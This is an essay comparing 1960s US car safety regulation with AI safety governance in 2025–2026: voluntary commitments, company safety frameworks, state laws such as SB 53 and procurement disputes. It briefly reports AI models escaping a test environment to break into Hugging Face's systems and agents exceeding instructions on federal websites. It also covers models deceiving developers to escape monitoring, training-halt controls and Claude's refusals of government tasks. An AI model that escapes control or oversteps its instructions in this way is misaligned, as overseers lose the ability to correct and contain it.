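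Leon Robertson, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, criticized Peltzman's assumptions and data in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977). Peltzman had counted motorcyclists with pedestrians as victims of regulated cars, although many more people were riding motorcycles by 1972. Robertson separated the two groups and dropped measures he considered distorting, and the revised model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. Graham and Garber (1984) showed in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* that reasonable changes to the model overturned Peltzman's result. They estimated that regulation saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Kahane's annual figures for the same decade, calculated by a different method, add up to about 29,000. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting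 Consumer Behavior*, reran the model with better data and found little or no offsetting.

Peltzman's general point still applies to crash studies, including Kahane's. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object that studies limited to crashes leave out the trips without one. If drivers with safer steering columns crashed more often, driver and passenger deaths would rise together, so the ratio Kahane used would not change. Suppose the column cuts a driver's risk of death in a given crash by 12 percent, but he has 5 percent more crashes. His overall risk then falls by about 8 percent.

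It is hard to believe that drivers completely canceled the benefit of the collapsible column. They would have had to crash 14 percent more often in response to a part that most of them could not see and had probably never thought about. Some offsetting is believable for a device that drivers notice, such as better brakes.

### Whyte and the long decline

Kenneth Whyte, who wrote *The Sack of Detroit*, thinks Congress was responding to a crisis that did not exist. According to Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'*, he argues that the death rate per mile had fallen by 80 percent between the early 1920s and the late 1950s under a policy of better roads, law enforcement and driver education, and that carmakers, prompted by the GSA, had then adopted nearly all the changes doctors wanted. In his view, Congress passed a punitive law anyway because GM had embarrassed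 itself at the hearings and spied on Nader.

The death rate did fall over the long term, by an average of 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010, according to Maheshri and Winston. A steady 3 percent would have cut the rate by 79 percent between 1960 and 2012, which is almost exactly what happened, so the trend alone gives no reason to suspect that Congress acted in 1966.

But the early gains came from things like better roads and drivers who had learned to drive, and a country can make those gains only once. The rate had stopped falling by 1961 and rose over the next three years. If safer cars provided about half of the later decline, as Kahane estimates, the trend continued partly because of them.

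Whyte's account of the GSA also gets the timing wrong. He says the carmakers adopted the doctors' list before Ribicoff's first hearing in March 1965, but by then the GSA had published only a draft, and the energy-absorbing column was still more than a year from going on sale. His claims about motives are better supported. Many members of Congress do seem to have voted to punish GM, and NHTSA tests later found that the Corvair handled about as well as some comparable cars. This is fair criticism of how Congress treated GM, but it doesn't affect the evidence on whether rigid steering shafts kill people.

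He also calls the regulation counterproductive. It did cost money. NHTSA estimates that technology linked to its standards, including devices that companies added before they had to, accounted for $2,428 of the price of an average 2019 car. The standards could have changed cars whether or not they were worth that cost.

### Powers the regulator did not use

Brenner testified when the first standards were just over a year old. He told Congress that the program to check whether cars complied had been "little more than a token effort." The agency had no test facility of its own. It had hired laboratories to test tires, and their 414 complete tests had produced 72 failures on 38 tires and led to the recall of about 83,000 tires. The agency had also missed the Act's deadline for a tire grading system because it could not find suitable tests.

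The duty to report defects had a much larger effect. Manufacturers had announced 360 campaigns covering more than 11.2 million vehicles since September 1966. The agency's own inquiries had prompted campaigns covering less than a quarter of these vehicles. Having to tell every owner about a defect evidently moved companies to act even though the government checked very little.

The history of airbags shows how long a regulator can take to use a power it already has. The government first proposed in 1969 to require passive protection in new cars. It adopted a rule and postponed it, and a court struck down part of it in 1972. In the meantime, the government allowed carmakers to install a device that stopped a car from starting until the front occupants had buckled up. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring it. Another Secretary adopted a new rule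 in 1977, but the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981 before it took effect. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had not justified the rescission, which led to Dole's compromise. Congress finally passed a law specifically requiring airbags in 1991, and they became compulsory in all new cars with the 1998 models. By 2012, according to Kahane, frontal airbags had saved about 43,000 people.

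For most of those 28 years the agency had the legal authority to require passive protection, but successive administrations disagreed and manufacturers could contest every step. Most of the delay had nothing to do with engineering, though some of it may have been useful, since early airbags could injure children and small adults.

The weaknesses Brenner described have also persisted. In 2015 the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that NHTSA's defect investigators did little to verify the data manufacturers gave them. The audit followed the case of a GM ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. NHTSA had received reports years earlier of airbags failing to deploy in cars with the switch, but had not opened an investigation. In 2023 the Inspector General found that the defects office was still missing its own deadlines.

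### Cars without the Act

Nobody can observe what would have happened after 1966 without the law. Kahane acknowledges that his total assumes nothing else would have changed. He points out that if deaths had kept climbing toward 60,000 a year, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people would have driven less.

For a single part, though, we can estimate a range. The steering column saves about 1,300 lives a year once every car has one, so each model year's cars save about 1,300 people over their time on the road. If Ford and the importers, with perhaps a third of the market, had waited five more years without a federal standard, about 2,200 more people would have died. If they had never adopted the column, the additional deaths by 2012 would have been about a third of the 80,000 lives Kahane estimates it saved, or 27,000.

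The lower figure is closer to what we would expect if competition made cars safer, and the higher figure is closer to what happened with the 33-cent steering wheel. Ford's record is mixed. It led the industry on safety in 1956 and then retreated, and ten years later it was the last of the big companies to fit a collapsing steering column. Compulsory standards would have made such a retreat illegal after 1968.

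## Compliance reviews of voluntary AI safety commitments

Writers on both sides of the argument over AI regulation have used the car as a precedent. The technology industry has warned, for example, that transparency rules would make AI unworkable. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026), an essay whose title plays on Nader's, dismisses such warnings as "a very old argument" that has been wrong before. On this view, people who trust the market have to explain why AI is different. Peter Lewis, head of the research firm Essential, compares unregulated AI to a driverless car without brakes or seat belts. Ainauten, an AI news site that summarized his column, objected that a car crash at least leaves physical evidence.

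The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* accepts that seat belts and backup cameras reduced harm, but argues that rules based on speculative fears could hold back driverless cars, which never get drunk or distracted. The 2021 Quillette article on Kenneth Whyte's history cites the historian Lizabeth Cohen, who traced a broad wave of consumer regulation to Nader's fight with GM. For anyone who shares Whyte's view of the 1966 Act, that wave is a reason not to pass a similar law for AI.

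R Street is right that cars were already killing people on a large scale in 1966, while many of the harms feared from AI have not happened. The car case therefore can't show that rules against those harms would be worth the cost. It is a better guide to what to expect when an industry writes its own safety rules and nobody can enforce them.

### Promises to two governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, report what their models could and could not do, and protect the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

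The commitments were loosely worded. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so it did not cover the models of a company just behind the leader. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the text did not specify how to test the models or who should do it, and that the companies would have tested them anyway. SAE's 1961 practice on belt anchorages had likewise followed what the major manufacturers had already decided to do.

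At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which state the capabilities a company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the safeguards for a threshold were not in place. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people said voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were faster than legislation and let policymakers see a possible rule in action.

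### Who sets the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before deploying it, and to have safeguards for a model with "Critical" capabilities even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI therefore defines the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed one, decides which safeguards are enough, and can rewrite the framework.

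The *AI Safety Index* (2026) found similar gaps in other companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the index twice a year. Its reviewers found that thresholds were rarely quantitative. They rated the framework of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as the most detailed. That framework names a responsible officer and provides for outside reviews. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against executives' wishes. Meta's framework gave its board no power over deployment. xAI's did not specify who decides, so the reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding."

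Companies also invite outsiders to test their models, but some pay the testers, and the testing can come late. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its flagship model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use." None of the nine companies in the index had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help a person do something dangerous.

A company that breaks its framework faces no penalty under it, and can avoid a breach by changing the text. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic, for example, had replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took these changes as a sign that the voluntary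 system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

The US government can stop a model. In June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. But the department was using export-control powers, not enforcing Anthropic's own safety framework.

### How reviewers scored the companies

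Wang and her colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the text of the commitments, and answered them for 16 companies using what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did worst on the three questions about protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

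These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its defenses against theft in detail. Some of the 11 companies also hardly develop models of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the commitments changed what companies did. The White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance.

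Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's index. They used public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table gives each company's main grades and its position on two outside commitments.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Seoul promise to publish a framework | EU code of practice |
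|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Published | Signed |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Published | Signed |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Published | Declined |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Signed, none published | No public stance |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | Did not sign | No public stance |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Published | Signed safety chapter only |
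| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Did not sign | No public stance |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Signed, none published | Signed |

Z.ai and Mistral broke the promise they made in Seoul to publish a safety framework. xAI published one, but it earned only a D, so the fact that a company has published a framework is little evidence that the framework is good.

The index's reviewers graded companies against their own view of good practice and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, so a company could get an F without breaking its word. Two of the indicators were whether a company had answered the institute's survey and whether its people had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Most companies had not promised to do either. The institute also acknowledges that it "cannot independently verify" what companies say about themselves.

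OpenAI could score 83 percent in one study and get a C grade in the other because it had kept most of its promises, but those promises were undemanding. Similarly, a seat belt could pass SAE's test and still be too weak for a government car. Both studies also rely on information that companies chose to release, just as buyers of the 1956 Ford had to rely on Ford's own crash photographs.

### OpenAI's two pauses

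In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

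Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. Astra was on the market by September 11. That day, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, which would be hard to agree on.

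OpenAI then paused alone for a second time. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dated the decision to September 25, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, said the pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and was prompted by a research model that had gained limited internet access. Either OpenAI paused five days before it told the public, or the two accounts date the pause from different steps.

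On September 28, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI described the documentation it thought developers should need before continuing such a run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on the framework. It therefore almost certainly resumed training before finishing its standard for doing so.

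The November account is more specific. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI reviews a model before its staff can use it, and again before release.

The pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down even when neither the law nor its rivals make it. No law required them, and President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," so OpenAI had less to fear from the White House than GM had in 1966. But the second pause lasted only eleven days. OpenAI may also have given up less than it seemed, because it was so short of computing power in September that, as Siddiqui reported, it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training could have freed some for existing customers.

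By December OpenAI was proposing safety thresholds that all leading developers would observe, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Representative Bennett had made the same argument for binding rules on carmakers. OpenAI's proposal did not settle what the first threshold would be or how developers would pass it.

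### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders can read the frameworks, compare old versions with new ones, and test a model once it is on sale. They can sometimes detect what a model does to other people's computers. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

Outside reviewers cannot directly see whether a training run has stopped, or whether a model in training can reach the internet. OpenAI's 35-second limit is a performance standard that an inspector could check with a stopwatch, but only if the company gave the inspector access.

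OpenAI has begun to do something like this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announces a pilot in which Transluce, Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR assess OpenAI's models and safeguards on its premises. The protocols cover interviews with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This gives outsiders much better access than Nader or Consumers Union had to a carmaker's laboratory. But OpenAI set up the arrangement itself, and an assessor that depends on the company's permission may hesitate to publish something that could end its access.

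### Compared with the SAE belt committee

| | SAE seat belt committee, early 1960s | A company's AI safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | 18 members, nine of them from carmakers | The company |
| Who can block a stricter rule | Any five members | The company's leadership |
| What the text requires | A belt that holds 4,000 pounds | Mostly qualitative thresholds |
| Who can check | Any laboratory that buys a belt | Outsiders for released models, and invited assessors for the rest |
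| How the text changes | Three-fourths votes at two levels | The company revises it |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | None, except where a law covers the same duty |

Industry has more control in AI on most of these points. The belt committee's outside members could refuse to approve a draft, whereas no outsider votes on OpenAI's framework. The committee also produced a number that others could check without anyone's permission.

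One advantage of separate frameworks over a committee is that Meta cannot veto a stricter rule at Anthropic, just as Chevrolet could not stop Ford from improving its door latches. Clauses that let a company relax its rules when a competitor does partly undo this advantage. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can cause the rest to loosen their rules.

The Frontier Model Forum, the closest AI counterpart to SAE, is an industry body that documents its members' safety methods and the known limitations of those methods. OpenAI wants to go further and develop voluntary standards with other leading developers, "with or without government support." If the developers proceed by consensus, they could end up, as SAE did, with a standard that every member already meets.

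In other ways AI policy is ahead of car policy before 1966. Anyone can read the companies' frameworks and see when a company removes a promise. The Future of Life Institute ranks companies by name, which the National Safety Council refused to do for cars in 1958. Governments have also created bodies to test AI models, whereas no public agency had that job for cars before 1966. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more countries now have such bodies.

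OpenAI has also asked for binding national rules, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. The AMA's companies, by contrast, resisted binding rules until Congress was about to impose them. Still, the index's reviewers thought OpenAI's lobbying often contradicted its public position, and cited the company's opposition to a California safety law.

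### A voluntary code backed by law

Signing the European Union's code of practice is voluntary, and the code is not legally binding. But companies can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. Meta declined to sign the code but still has to comply with the Act.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of such models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $400,000 under the 1966 car law.

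The best evidence that the EU code changes behavior comes from incident reporting. The code requires signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. In May 2026, however, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets the code and a California law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes the accompanying procedure for external reporting. OpenAI says the new document addresses specific regulatory obligations, while the older framework includes practices that go beyond them.

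The code has had less effect on the promises that would be hardest to keep. Mistral signed it but still had no public framework, though it may have written one for regulators. As the legal deadlines approached, five companies published or expanded their frameworks, but four of them had also weakened their pledges to pause.

The cost of complying may also determine how far the code's effects spread beyond Europe. OpenAI wrote one document for both California and the EU because a reporting procedure, like a seat belt anchorage, costs little to apply everywhere. Delaying a model is expensive, and if the Commission required a delay, the company could still sell the model in the United States, just as carmakers once fitted exhaust controls only to the cars they sold in California.

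## State AI laws and government purchasing rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, lets the state fine an AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. Like the state seat belt laws of the early 1960s, it allows one state to regulate a product that a few companies make for the whole country.

### What SB 53 requires

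The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Most of the duties and all the fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the risks of using its own models internally. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or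 serious injury. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. As with the carmakers after 1966, the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

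Making frameworks enforceable gives companies a reason to word them vaguely. A company could be fined for carrying on past a threshold at which it had promised to pause, but not if it had promised only to consider pausing. It can also change its promise, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause by June 2026, probably mostly because of competition, though the law gave them this further reason to prefer weaker wording.

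### Disclosure and tested safety

New York's belt law barred the sale of a new car without two front belts that met a state standard. SB 53, by contrast, sets no level of danger at which a company must hold back a model, and the state does not test models before release. If a company's framework allowed the release of a very dangerous model, the company could legally release it after publishing an accurate report. A comparable law for cars would have made GM publish its steering column tests but let it sell the car whatever the results.

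Such a law would still have been useful in 1960, when buyers had no way to compare the safety of different models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends starting with disclosure, which makes companies produce evidence. It argues that writing rules too early could entrench policies that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of seat belts gives this argument some support, since a permanent rule requiring lap belts in 1955 might have delayed better belts.

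But disclosure only helps if it covers the events that matter. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law's definitions, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

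The law's limits reflect politics within California more than divided jurisdiction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The industry was divided over SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, along with safety and labor groups, while several trade associations opposed it or wanted it amended.

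Newsom has since moved toward stricter rules. In September he told state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the agencies produce a test that a model must pass before release, California will have gone beyond disclosure, as it did with exhaust controls in the 1960s.

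### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance." The group could not sue under SB 53 because only the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can do so, and he does not appear to have brought any case under the law by December.

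Bonta has used other laws against AI companies. In January he demanded that xAI stop the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Investigators can find such images online and identify the victims. But to prove that a company ignored its own framework, they would probably need its internal test results and records of who approved the release. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta's office was adding in-house AI expertise, which it would need for such a case.

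### Can one company obey three states?

New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

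According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require the same frameworks and transparency reports. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can write further rules. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the state's Attorney General can also enforce some of the Act's duties. Illinois had enacted a similar law, SB 315, by October 2026.

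The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a bill that two members of Congress drafted in June 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois | June 2026 federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations | $1 million, with each day a separate violation |
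| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required | Required every six months |

None of these differences would force a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The audit Illinois requires costs money, but the other states don't forbid audits. The strictest state therefore sets the minimum standard for the whole country, at least for disclosure. Meeting that standard everywhere costs very little, since a report published for California can also be read in Texas. Companies' lawyers have to check several definitions of an incident, but that is a small burden for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

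California's exhaust rules changed only the cars sold in California, because building a second version was cheaper than fitting the equipment nationwide. An AI safety framework normally covers a model wherever people use it, so divided jurisdiction would be a weaker explanation for any failure of state AI laws than it was for the failure of state car rules.

If a state restricts what a model may produce, a company could comply in that state alone by using a filter that applies only there. xAI, for example, has said it blocks users from generating the disputed images in places where they are illegal. A safeguard trained into the model itself is harder to vary by location, so a state that required one might change the model for everyone.

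State laws would directly conflict if one required what another prohibited, for example if one made developers keep users' conversations for investigators and another made them delete the same conversations for privacy. Mandatory safety tests could also diverge once California's agencies and New York's new office start writing their own rules. So far the states have mostly copied one another. California has applied the uniformity argument to its own cities and counties, since SB 53 overrides any local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

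### The fight over preemption

Opponents of state AI laws first sought a ten-year moratorium on them, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard." The order aimed to avoid "50 discordant State" standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

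When President Johnson warned governors about fifty different state standards in 1966, he was asking Congress for federal safety standards to replace them. Trump's order attacked the state laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the administration still needed help from the courts or Congress.

In March 2026, according to Biometric Update, the White House asked Congress to let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children but bar them from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon." Bonta argued against giving Congress exclusive authority because Congress had deadlocked on both data protection and AI.

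The June draft, the Great American AI Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would copy most of the states' disclosure duties into federal law. Federally licensed auditors would judge whether each large developer's safeguards were adequate, which goes beyond checking that it had published the right documents. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. The sponsors argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines."

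Industry, labor and civil society groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal attempt so far, but wanted Congress to narrow the preemption and strengthen the federal powers before passing anything like it.

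The 1966 Act supports the institute's point about preemption. It took away a state's power over an aspect of a car's performance only when a federal standard covered that aspect. The June draft would displace any state law that specifically regulated model development, even where there was no federal rule. California's planned safety standards could then be displaced without a federal replacement.

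Obernolte and Trahan backed a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Of the three bills, this draft is the closest to the bargain of 1966, in which the states lost authority over new cars and a federal agency gained the power to keep unsafe ones off the market. Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December.

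xAI has meanwhile challenged a different California law in federal court. That law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of it as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." According to The American Bazaar, the judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI's complaint was about having to disclose anything, not about conflicting state rules. It also argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. Carmakers could hardly have said that about a seat belt, so disclosure laws may be easier to challenge on this ground than rules about the product itself.

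### What federal buyers ask for

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. An agency must test an AI system and assess its likely impact before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and must monitor the system once it is in use. The purchasing memorandum covers matters such as protecting government data and avoiding dependence on one supplier. In December 2025 the office added that the language models agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral.

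These rules mainly concern whether a system suits the agency's purpose. An agency that wants a model to sort benefit claims has to find out whether it sorts them correctly, but not whether it could also help someone attack a power company. A June 2026 executive order created a federal program that tests models for such dangers, but developers choose whether to take part, so the tests are not a condition of sale.

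In its 1965 standards, the GSA asked carmakers for more protection than they were offering, but some federal buyers now want AI companies to remove restrictions on how their models are used. In March 2026 the GSA drafted terms for civilian contracts that would require suppliers to allow any lawful government use of their models. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the same issue.

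### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. When the company refused to relax them, the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. The label barred the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that designating the company a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation," as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. But the government could not order all federal agencies to cut ties with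 Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

In a separate case under a 2018 supply chain security law, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users had requested. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

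The Pentagon had a practical reason to object to such restrictions, since a model that refuses a task during a military operation could endanger the people relying on it. The majority thought the President and the Secretary of War should weigh that risk. But the restrictions were also safety measures, and the government used its position as a customer against a company that kept them. Other developers may now hesitate to write similar limits into their contracts.

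Federal contracts can also weaken state safety law. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a military contract required a company to keep a model's risk assessment entirely secret, for example, the company might not have to publish the summary that California requires.

### How much leverage the government has

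The government's direct purchases are probably a small part of the leading developers' sales. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, receiving the full $200 million in one year would amount to 1 percent of revenue. The GSA's share of the car market in 1966 was similar, at about one car in 150.

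Civilian agencies offered even less. In August 2025 the GSA arranged for them to use ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency for a year. The companies presumably hoped that agencies would come to depend on their products and pay more later. An agency paying $1 has little leverage to demand extra safety testing. The GSA had a milder version of this problem in 1968, when its $1,500 price cap left it with a single bidder.

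Even a small government order could change a product in 1966 because carmakers had to spread the cost of designing a part over many cars. AI developers have the same reason to reuse a safeguard they have paid to develop. But they can give one customer different settings or contract terms at little cost, so a federal requirement might never reach the public version.

The government has more influence through its contractors. A company that sells to the Pentagon may have to stop using Claude in that work, and could drop it elsewhere to avoid running two systems. Anthropic could therefore lose much more than its federal sales. Even so, the threat did not make Anthropic give up its contract terms.

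A rule for contractors would not necessarily reward safer models. If the government barred Chinese models from federal contract work, for example, it would exclude a Chinese model that did well in safety tests, but a company could still sell the government an American model that had not been tested for safety.

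## AI incident records, safety tests and blame placed on users

A federal buyer comparing the safety of two AI models in 2026 could read far more about them than the GSA could about a Ford and a Chevrolet in 1965, but almost none of it would count the people harmed. Carmakers' engineers mostly knew how to protect people in a crash, but the public could not tell which company had failed to do it. The situation with AI is closer to the reverse, because outsiders can compare models by name but even the developers do not reliably know how to prevent the behavior that worries them most.

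### How a case gets on record

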